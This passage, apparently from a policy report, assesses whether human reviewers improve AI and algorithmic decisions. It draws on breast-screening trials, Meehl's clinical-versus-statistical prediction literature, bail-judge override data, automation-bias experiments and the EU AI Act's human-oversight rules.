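Radiologists in the AI-supported arm found 29% more cancers than those in the other arm (confidence interval 9% to 51%), without a significant rise in false positives. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), radiologists called back 2.2% of women in the AI arm and 2.0% in the other, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both.

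If workload means the number of readings, a 44.2% saving implies that only about 12 scans in 100 still had two readers. On that assumption, radiologists with AI found about 5.7 cancers per 1,000 readings, compared with 2.5 under double reading. Hedges' g for accuracy would not measure this benefit, which may be the main one for a programme short of radiologists.

An interval cancer is one that a doctor diagnoses after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. The rate of these cancers is the closest thing in this literature to a direct measure of a screening programme's failures, since it doesn't depend on a panel's opinion of the scan. The trial's main question was whether doing fewer readings would lead to more missed cancers. The researchers decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an interval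 cancer rate more than 20% higher than in the other arm. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the upper limit was just below the 1.20 threshold. The AI-supported arm had roughly 82 interval cancers and the other about 93, a difference that chance could easily produce, so the trial showed only that AI-supported reading was not much worse.

### What a trial with patients adds

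A screening programme can find more cancers by catching dangerous ones early or by overdiagnosis, which means finding slow ones that would never have caused trouble. Interval cancers help distinguish the two. MASAI's AI arm found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. The rise in sensitivity doesn't show which kind the extra cancers were, because sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening found, and overdiagnosed cancers raise it too.

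Some evidence favours the AI. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the expert panel notes that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and interprets this as a real benefit. Gommers and colleagues also found fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), though they present these as descriptive figures. Later screening rounds would be more informative, because if the AI found cancers early, the next round should find fewer in the women it screened. Showing that these women live longer would take many more years.

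Reader experiments cannot answer these questions, because their participants judge old scans and no patient's treatment depends on their answers. These conditions can also make AI look better than it would in practice. *ESR Essentials*, practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that in reader studies of standard mammograms, AI alone had a clearly higher AUC than the radiologists (0.87 against 0.81). When researchers instead compared AI with radiologists' original readings of mammograms from consecutive women in real screening programmes, the two performed about the same.

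The PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, evaluates the routine use of AI in Germany's national programme. The German programme, like Sweden's, has two radiologists read each scan, with a consensus conference where needed. Studies of routine use have the advantage of involving ordinary staff and patients, but they do not assign women at random, so the AI group may differ from the comparison group in ways that affect detection.

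The European panel summarises two non-randomised studies with results in the same direction as MASAI's. In one, detection rose by 17%, reading workload fell by 34% and false positives fell by 32%. In the other, detection rose by 18%, and the share of recalled women who turned out to have cancer rose by 20%. AI-STREAM, a Korean study in a programme where only one radiologist reads each scan, found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.01 without. The MASAI result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one Swedish programme. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a pooled ratio of 1.13 across the prospective studies (interval 0.83 to 1.55) but advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions.

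### What is missing without an AI-only arm

MASAI found that radiologists working with AI did better than the standard arrangement of radiologists alone, with far less human work. For a health service deciding whether to change its programme, this is the comparison that matters most. The trial had no AI-only group, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

Judging by the trial's workload figure, about 12% of scans got the top score of 10, but radiologists recalled only about 2% of women. So even if every recall had come from that group, the radiologists cleared more than four in five of its scans. An AI that recalled everyone with a score of 10 would have caused many false alarms. An AI working alone would use a stricter threshold, but we can't tell from the trial how many cancers it would then miss.

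Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did test the AI alone. Each woman's scans were read in several ways, which allowed direct comparison with ordinary double reading by two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (interval 1.00 to 1.09), and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). Both were non-inferior to double reading. By the ratio of these figures, one radiologist plus AI found about 6% more cancers than AI alone, although the intervals overlap.

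"AI alone" in that trial still involved people. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that scans above a set risk score went to the consensus conference even when no radiologist had picked them out, so radiologists could still dismiss the AI's false alarms before anyone called a woman back. The AI replaced the people who search the scans but not those who decide what to do about a suspicious one, and a fully automatic programme remains untested.

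The comparison will also change as the software changes. MASAI used version 1.7 of its program. In Norwegian screening data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had caught, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the newer version would send about half as many of these cancers to a single reader. The two versions gave the top score to nearly the same share of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed (45.0% and 44.5%).

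### Radiologists and AI over two years

Trials usually end before doctors have settled into a way of using the AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. They agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. The radiologists rejected 30% of the positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year.

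The override rate may have fallen because the radiologists learned, case by case, that the software was usually right, which most experiments leave no time for. Or they may have stopped checking as carefully. Override rates can't distinguish these explanations because they don't measure whether the rejections were correct.

Patient mortality did not change, while the number of scans rose by 16%, the number each radiologist read per month nearly doubled and reading speed held steady. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI improved the workflow without harming patients. The mortality result is reassuring about large harms, but mortality is a crude measure of diagnostic quality. It rarely reflects the harm done by treating a patient for a clot that isn't there.

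Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while some of their colleagues accepted nearly all of them. Female radiologists were 6 percentage points less likely than male radiologists to override the AI. Unless these doctors were seeing very different patients, they cannot all have been using the software well.

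## Experts who can overrule a statistical rule: reviews since 1954 and records of real decisions

Psychologists have studied decisions like a radiologist's rejection of a program's finding since the 1950s, when the "program" was usually a formula worked out by hand. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, framed the debate in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, a professional forms a judgement by thinking over facts about a person, such as test scores, life history and interview impressions. In statistical (or "mechanical") prediction, an equation or table fixed in advance combines the facts, so the same facts always give the same answer.

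Meehl found about 20 studies that had compared professionals' predictions with a statistical formula's, on outcomes such as success in training and reoffending on parole. The formula did at least as well in all but one, and the exception disappeared when that study was later rescored. In a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that later studies tended "overwhelmingly" to agree with the earlier ones.

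*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest review of this work, covers 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than professionals on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and professionals in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were close. The formulas' advantage did not depend on the type of judgement or the professionals' experience. Professionals did relatively worse when the information included an interview.

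Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, attribute the few exceptions partly to chance and partly to professionals having had information that the formula lacked. The second explanation suggests that human reviewers might improve on a formula's predictions when they have such information.

### When the expert sees the formula's answer

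A formula that beats an expert working alone might still do worse than an expert who has seen its answer. Most of the 136 comparisons don't test this, because they include scores for the human alone and the formula alone but not for the two together.

In a 1966 review, Jack Sawyer sorted 45 studies by whether people or instruments had collected the facts, and by whether a person or a formula had combined them. He also separated two hybrids. In one, a clinician saw the formula's prediction before making the final prediction. In the other, the formula used the clinician's prediction as an additional input.

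Formulas combined facts better than clinicians did, regardless of how the facts had been collected. Clinicians who saw the formula's prediction and made the final decision did not outperform it. But their observations often improved the formula's predictions, so Sawyer favoured having experts supply information and letting the formula combine it. The physical therapists in Lee and colleagues' study worked in much the same way, correcting an AI system's reading of individual features.

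Leli and Filskov (1984) tested how well clinicians could identify patients with progressive brain impairment from intelligence tests. A statistical rule classified 83% of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians classified 58% correctly alone and 75% when they also saw the rule's results, while inexperienced clinicians classified 63% and 68% correctly. Both groups did better with the rule but worse than the rule alone. The same pattern, augmentation without synergy, appears in the 2024 synthesis, which covers far more complex AI.

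### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case where anyone should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but a colleague knows that he broke his leg this morning. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data, but this fact outweighs everything else. People who defend an expert's right to override a rule usually have a case like this in mind.

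The broken-leg example is convincing because a broken leg is decisive and easy to recognise. Most reasons for an override are weaker. Suppose the formula predicts a cinema visit on 1,000 evenings and is right on 900. On ten of the other evenings the professor has a broken leg, and a colleague who overrides the formula only then gets 910 right. A second colleague also overrides it on 40 evenings when it is raining or the professor looks tired, but the professor goes anyway on 30 of them. These extra overrides correct ten errors but introduce 30, so this colleague gets 890 right, fewer than the formula alone, despite catching every broken leg.

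Campagner and colleagues turn Meehl's ideas into formal conditions for yes-no decisions. "Meehl's postulate" holds when the algorithm is better than the human at identifying both positive cases, such as sick patients, and negative ones. This is stricter than requiring higher overall accuracy, which an algorithm could achieve by being much better at only one of the two. The "broken leg" condition holds when the human is right about some positive cases and some negative cases that the algorithm gets wrong. Both conditions can hold at once, because a program that finds more sick patients than a doctor does may still miss a few the doctor would find.

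However, the formal broken-leg condition is very easy to meet. In Campagner and colleagues' baseline setting, where neither partner is perfect and their errors are independent, the human will be right on some of the algorithm's errors, as a coin toss would be. Meehl's example requires much more, because the colleague knows that the professor's leg is broken. Meeting the formal condition makes synergy possible but does not show that anyone can tell which cases to override.

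### Bail judges and a risk score

The most informative records of real decisions by experts who can overrule a statistical rule come from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, analysed 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

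The algorithm is a simple points system based on facts such as age, past arrests and pending charges. It scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention only when the new-arrest score is 6, which happens in about 16% of cases. Judges see the scores in a report that also contains facts the algorithm doesn't use, such as the defendant's address, a detailed description of the charges and any concerns that a court officer has noted. They usually decide from this report before a hearing that lasts less than five minutes.

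Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. Angelova and colleagues had to solve two problems to find out whether these overrides helped.

The first was that a judge may override the algorithm because she is more lenient, not because she disagrees about who is risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 85% of defendants, she is compared with an algorithm that releases the 85% with the lowest risk scores. Any difference in their misconduct rates (the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again) then comes from how they rank defendants, not from how lenient the judge is.

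The second was that someone in jail cannot miss a court date, so when a judge detained a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody knows what would have happened on release. Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota, which assigns judges to defendants almost at random within a given shift. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of people, and comparing judges gives some information about the defendants whom only some of them would release.

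They proceeded as follows:

1. Take all defendants with a risk score at or below some cutoff.
2. For each judge, calculate the share of this group she released and the misconduct rate among those she released.
3. Plot the 62 judges, fit a line through the points, and extend it to a release rate of 100%.
4. Read off the misconduct rate there. It estimates what would have happened if every defendant in the group had gone free, which is what an algorithm using that cutoff would do.
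5. Repeat for other cutoffs, to cover the full range of the judges' release rates.

The algorithm recommended releasing about 84.5% of defendants, and their estimated misconduct rate was 13.8%. A judge who released the same share would have to keep misconduct below 13.8% to beat the algorithm.

A human checkpoint has to do better than the algorithm alone, and few of these judges did. After allowing for chance variation in each judge's cases, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% did worse, with a standard error of 6 points. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, which is roughly 300 extra offences a year.

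They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. It depends on the estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if the court released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those the judges actually released. Taken literally, the judges detained people who were safer on average than those they released. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of 1 point, so the gap could be due to chance.

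The main result is more robust. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm stayed close to 90% when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society (91%). The judges were therefore unlikely to be succeeding at a different goal, such as preventing only the worst crimes. In every subgroup of defendants, by race, age, education and severity of charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The algorithm is not very sophisticated, and the share of judges doing worse rose to 95% against a modern machine-learning model trained on the same inputs.

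### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges, about six people, did better than the algorithm. Given the standard error of 6 points, the true share could be anywhere from close to zero to about 20%. The evidence that judges differ consistently in skill is stronger. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges predicted from the earlier half to be 1 point worse than the algorithm were on average 0.69 points worse in the later half.

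To study what set the better judges apart, they divided the 62 judges into two groups. The "high-skill" group included every judge with less than a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, so some of its members probably did do worse. As a group, though, the high-skill judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it. The high-skill group's advantage is probably overstated, because the researchers used the same cases to form the groups and to measure the gap.

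The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores. Years of experience, gender, race, political party and a law degree did not significantly predict who was in the high-skill group. Of the eight characteristics tested, only past police work did. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in that group, but testing eight characteristics can produce one such result by chance.

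The difference between high-skill and low-skill judges seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm did not have. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the information available to the algorithm. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than their model, so the other information they considered improved their decisions. The low-skill judges did worse than theirs, and would have made better decisions by applying their usual approach to the algorithm's information and ignoring everything else.

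In the records, low-skill judges were less likely than high-skill judges to release defendants without a telephone number or with an address in another state, though neither predicts risk well. They were more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race.

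Judges also responded to events unrelated to the case in front of them. After a defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the release rate of the judge who heard that case fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. The extra detentions were mainly of defendants whom the algorithm rated as low risk, and misconduct among those released hardly changed. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. They fell by 5.6 points among low-skill judges and did not fall among high-skill judges, but each estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the difference between the groups is only borderline significant.

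The high-skill judges may have succeeded partly because of the release conditions they set, not only because they predicted better. They were 12.8 points more likely than the others to order supervision before trial and 9.3 points more likely to set drug or alcohol conditions, while the low-skill judges relied more on cash bail. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, some of the high-skill judges' advantage comes from changing what defendants did rather than foreseeing it. The method cannot separate the two effects because it treats every case as a choice between release and detention. The court benefits either way, but what other judges could learn from the high-skill judges depends on how much each effect contributed.

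### Hiring managers and doctors

The evidence on hiring is similar but less direct. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs and let managers hire against its recommendation. According to Angelova and colleagues, managers who overrode the test often ended up with worse hires. The study compared managers with one another and did not measure how the test would have performed alone. It suggests that firms would gain if the managers who override most did so less, but it doesn't show whether the best number of overrides is zero or just small.

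Among the bail judges, by contrast, how often a judge overrode the algorithm did not predict how well that judge performed. Override rates might therefore help an organisation evaluate its reviewers in one setting but not in another.

Angelova and colleagues also cite two studies of doctors who depart from treatment guidelines, which are a kind of statistical rule. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients. Angelova and colleagues suggest that this may reflect greater expertise. It might equally reflect overconfidence, since how often people follow a guideline does not show whether they benefited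 from ignoring it.

### What real stakes change

In the usual laboratory task, a wrong answer costs a participant a small bonus at most. A bail judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may face public anger, and some judges have to win elections. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so greater scrutiny made judges follow the algorithm more without making their decisions noticeably more accurate.

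Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, though this does not show whether the decisions improved. Albright argues that a recommendation changes what judges risk by making certain decisions. For example, a judge who has followed official advice may expect less blame if the defendant reoffends. Online workers labelling photographs have no such reason to agree with an AI, so experiments with them may miss one of the main reasons officials accept its advice.

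Records of real decisions also show how experts perform when they have information that would be hard to supply in an experiment, such as a court officer's note that a defendant may be a danger to a witness. Defenders of human review often argue that laboratory tasks leave out this kind of knowledge. The judges in the bail records had such information, and most of them still did worse than a points system that did not use it.

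### The outcome nobody sees

The weakness of all such records is that some outcomes are missing, because the decision of a court or hiring office determines which outcomes exist. In an experiment with old X-rays, by contrast, researchers can score every answer, including the ones a participant rejected. Without the rota, Angelova and colleagues could only have assumed the best or the worst about everyone in jail, which would have left the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0% to 98%.

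Their answer of 90% therefore depends on the line they drew through the judges' results and extended to full release. The extension is short because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse. Few workplaces could repeat this analysis, because it needs cases assigned more or less at random and a measurable goal that everyone agrees on. Bail comes close because the law requires these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A manager hiring staff or a caseworker assessing a family usually has several aims, and researchers might mistake a difference in aims for a lack of skill.

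The bail study also has no human-alone condition, since every judge saw the algorithm's scores. It shows that the judges, with the scores, usually did worse than the algorithm alone, but not whether they made better decisions than they would have without the scores.

Like the researchers, judges do not know what detained defendants would have done if released. A judge may later hear that a released defendant was arrested again, but will never find out that a detained defendant would have come back to court. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. That would help only with mistaken releases, and could push judges towards detaining more people, as a single shocking case already did for a few shifts. To show judges their mistaken detentions, a court would have to tell them how similar defendants fared after a more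 lenient colleague released them.

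## What the evidence says about human approval of AI decisions

When an AI performs better than the staff who approve its outputs, most of the evidence goes against the usual expectation that staff will catch its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues found an average loss of 0.54 in such experiments, and the bail judges did worse than their points system. If an organisation with a strong AI adds an approval step purely to raise accuracy, accuracy is more likely to fall.

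These results mostly count every mistake equally, and many people who defend human review don't.

### Rare, costly errors

One referee of the 2024 paper objected on this point. In the review file that Nature Human Behaviour published, the referee accepted that algorithms can beat people at predicting who will offend on bail or at reading scans. But the referee wrote that people stay involved because of worries about "tail performance", meaning how a system does in unusual cases, where it may fail badly. A supervised AI will be slower than an unsupervised one and may be no more accurate on average, but it could still be worth having if the supervisor prevents an occasional disaster. The editors listed this among the most important concerns and asked the team how their method could deal with it.

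Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the objection when they proposed weighting each kind of error by its expected harm. They also argued that augmentation is a suitable measure in high-stakes settings, but that doesn't answer the objection, because an improvement over people working without AI doesn't show whether reviewers stop the AI's worst failures.

The earlier example of 1,000 cases shows what a cost-weighted measure would do. The AI gets 900 cases right, and the reviewer corrects 40 of its errors but spoils 54 of its correct answers. Let M be the cost of leaving one of the AI's errors in place and S the cost of spoiling a correct answer. The reviewer is worth having if

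40 × M > 54 × S,

which means that M must be more than 1.35 times S. That is a low bar in many fields, and a reviewer who lowers accuracy from 90% to 88.6% could easily clear it.

Review time increases how much each corrected error must save. *For the record*, a review of tools that draft clinical notes from speech, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that speed, reviewing 1,000 cases takes 75 hours, which costs £2,250 at £30 an hour. If a spoiled answer costs £50, the 54 spoiled answers cost £2,700. To cover both costs, each corrected error must save at least £124, about 2.5 times the cost of a spoiled answer.

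The figure of 1.35 also applies only if the reviewer corrects one kind of error and introduces another. A yes-or-no question allows two kinds of error, such as missing a cancer and raising a false alarm. The 1.35 applies if all 40 corrected errors were missed cancers and all 54 spoiled answers became false alarms. Suppose instead that the reviewer is too quick to dismiss possible cancers, and corrects 10 missed cancers and 30 false alarms while creating 44 new missed cancers and 10 new false alarms. The result is 34 more missed cancers and 20 fewer false alarms. The worse a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm, the stronger the case for removing this reviewer. An office therefore has to know which kind of error its reviewers correct before it can defend them by arguing that the errors they correct are worse than the ones they introduce.

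The bar also rises as the AI improves, if the reviewer keeps correcting 40% of its errors and spoiling 6% of its correct answers.

| AI's accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Correct answers spoiled per 1,000 cases | How many times more an error must cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 54 | 1.35 |
| 99% | 4 | 59 | 15 |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 60 | 150 |

Some errors are 150 times worse than a needless intervention, so the referee's argument can hold even in the last row. But the table assumes that reviewers still catch 40% of errors when only one case in a thousand contains an error.

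### Do reviewers catch the errors?

The closest tests come from medicine, where researchers have planted errors in material for doctors to check. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians did not adequately address the errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Three quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) gives a catch rate of about a quarter to a third for this study, for both factual errors and omissions. At a 30% catch rate, the reviewer in the 1,000-case example would correct 30 errors instead of 40, and the break-even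 cost ratio would rise from 1.35 to 1.8.

Radiologists also did poorly when given wrong advice on mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing a category they believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so even they were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Five radiology societies refer to a similar study in their joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, and write that recent research casts doubt on the assumption that a reader and an AI will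 catch each other's mistakes.

Experience appeared to protect readers from the AI's false alarms in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested nine readers on 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Each group had too few readers to measure how well experts resist false alarms.

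The best evidence in favour of review comes from speech-recognition notes, where *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review probably worked better here than in the other studies because of what the reviewers knew. A clinician checking a note of their own consultation remembers what the patient said, so a wrongly transcribed drug name stands out. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study had only the patient's message and their medical knowledge. Omissions were still hard to spot in speech-recognition notes, because the reader has to notice something that isn't on the page.

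None of these studies tests rare errors. The AI was wrong in 4 of 18 drafts and in 12 of the 40 mammogram suggestions after the first ten, far more often than in the cases the referee had in mind. People may do worse when errors are rare. In a visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people looking for a particular kind of object in cluttered pictures missed about 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Searching pictures isn't the same as reviewing an AI's decisions, but a reviewer who has approved 500 correct proposals in a row is in a similar position. The referee may still be right that people stop rare disasters, but showing this would take direct evidence, and the catch rates for common errors are not encouraging.

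### Which baseline is right when the law bars automation

Some people would reject the comparison with AI alone where the law rules out full automation. If a benefits office must have a caseworker decide, it can only choose whether the caseworker uses the software.

Augmentation, the team's gain over humans working alone, is a sound basis for deciding whether to buy the software but a poor way to judge the review step. Suppose that caseworkers alone get 70% of claims right and new software alone gets 90%. A caseworker who approves everything without reading it also gets 90%, a gain of 20 points over working alone. A conscientious caseworker who corrects some of the software's errors but changes a somewhat larger number of correct answers to wrong ones gets 88.6%. Augmentation ranks the first caseworker above the second, although the law presumably requires a person so that someone will check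 the claims as the second one does.

A legislature bars automation partly because it believes that people improve the decisions. If researchers then leave out the AI-alone score because automation is illegal, nobody can test that belief. The score is worth having even where nobody may act on it, since it shows the public how much accuracy is lost by having a person decide. In the invented office from the start of the report, the loss was 3 correct decisions per 100 claims, which a legislature might reasonably accept in return for other benefits.

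### Reasons for review other than accuracy

One benefit of human approval is accountability, meaning that someone must answer for a decision. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* points out that a human-AI team can outperform both its members and still undermine accountability and patients' trust, or make more mistakes about particular groups. It therefore treats synergy as one piece of evidence that a decision process is reliable, alongside others such as fairness and legal compliance. Turchi and colleagues add that when a decision emerges from exchanges between people and AI, it becomes hard to trace who contributed what. They want evaluators to check whether a system preserves people's autonomy or turns them into "rubber-stampers". If a caseworker signs off on a decision without time to read the file, the public can blame someone who had little control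 over the result.

Patients also seem to want a human involved. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) cites a survey of 11,004 American adults in which 60% were uncomfortable with healthcare providers relying on AI for diagnosis and treatment. It also cites work by Riedl and colleagues in which trust, willingness to share information and adherence to treatment were highest with human doctors, lower with doctors using AI, and lowest with AI alone. Patients who tell an AI less or ignore its advice may end up worse off than they would with a slightly less accurate doctor, and accuracy scores on written cases don't measure this effect.

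These preferences depend on the setting. When a British citizens' jury had to choose between a more accurate system and a more explainable one, 86% to 92% chose accuracy for healthcare, but the preference reversed in areas such as criminal justice. Patients may also assume that the doctor really checks the AI's answer. If so, a review that catches a quarter of errors gives them the doctor's involvement they want but less protection than they expect.

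Contestability is the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it. The evidence supports this form of review more than routine approval. People do best when they have information that the AI lacks, and someone who appeals against a refused benefit usually brings some, such as a letter from an employer. Appeals also don't require anyone to approve the decisions that go unchallenged. However, they only help people who know that they can appeal and have the time to do it.

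The last ground for human approval is values. Another referee of the 2024 paper argued that people may always have to be involved, whatever the effect on performance, because an AI could score well on its target by recommending things that no one would accept. The referee's example was the pandemic lockdowns, which were good for the climate. Vaccaro and colleagues responded by adding AI that "does not align with human values" to the cases where augmentation is a suitable measure. But a person who approves individual outputs is badly placed to fix a wrong target. If benefits software counts only overpayments as errors, each refusal may look reasonable by itself, and the problem appears only in the totals. The people who choose the target and examine the totals have a better chance of noticing it.

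### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Organisations that use these systems have a separate duty to assign competent people to oversee them (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026).

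Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is the remote identification of people by their biometric data, where at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for policing and border control. For other uses, the wording seems to allow other arrangements, such as reviewing selected cases.

The article also sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. Its provision on automation bias concerns awareness, which alone often isn't enough to prevent it. Warnings did little to help the participants who judged flagged hotel reviews, and training did not stop the radiologists from misusing the chest X-ray model's advice.

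An organisation can't escape these duties by adding a reviewer. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under draft guidelines the European Commission published in May 2026, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk. Human oversight is one of the requirements a high-risk system must meet. In May 2026 there was still little technical guidance on how to provide it. Data Protection Report wrote that month that drafts of three planned European standards, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, had reached public consultation, while most of the others were still in preparation.

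The EU has also postponed the duties. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, as *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms. A benefits office would probably fall under the first date and a maker of radiology software under the second. Both have time to find out whether their reviewers can do what the law requires.

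### Green's argument, and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by automation, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human input to be "meaningful". He argues that all of them assume abilities that the evidence suggests people generally lack, since people struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and often override it in the wrong cases.

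His second objection is that requiring human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm, because the overseer appears to make it safe. When something goes wrong, the overseer gets blamed instead of the people who bought or built the algorithm. Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show with evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would review that justification before the agency could go ahead.

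Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), accepts that human overseers are unreliable but does not conclude that the law should give up on them. He distinguishes overseers who help make a decision from those who correct a decision the AI has made, because the two need different kinds of support. He draws on democratic theory, which has long dealt with officials nobody can fully trust, to recommend safeguards such as fixed terms, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons.

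A second reply is that not everyone fails. Clinicians correct most of the serious errors in speech-recognition notes, very experienced readers resisted false aneurysm findings, and a few of the bail judges did better than the algorithm. This weakens any claim that people can't oversee AI, but it also supports Green's remedy. If most reviewers fail, an agency can't assume that its own will succeed, so it has to test them.

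The third reply is correct that oversight serves purposes other than accuracy, but Green's objection about blame applies to it. Accountability and the ability to contest decisions both require a person with the time, information and authority to change the result, and a policy that only requires someone to sign off provides none of these.

### Judging the reviewer and judging the whole system

Testing the reviewers and testing the whole system can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the office in the 1,000-case example switches to software that gets 970 cases right. Reviewers now catch only 20% of the errors, or 6 of 30, because the remaining errors are harder to spot. They also trust the software more and wrongly change only 1% of its correct answers, about 10. The final score is 966, up from 886. A manager who tests only the reviewers would see that their catch rate has halved and might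 go back to the old software. Testing only the whole system would show the improvement, but the manager might miss that the software would have scored 970 without reviewers.

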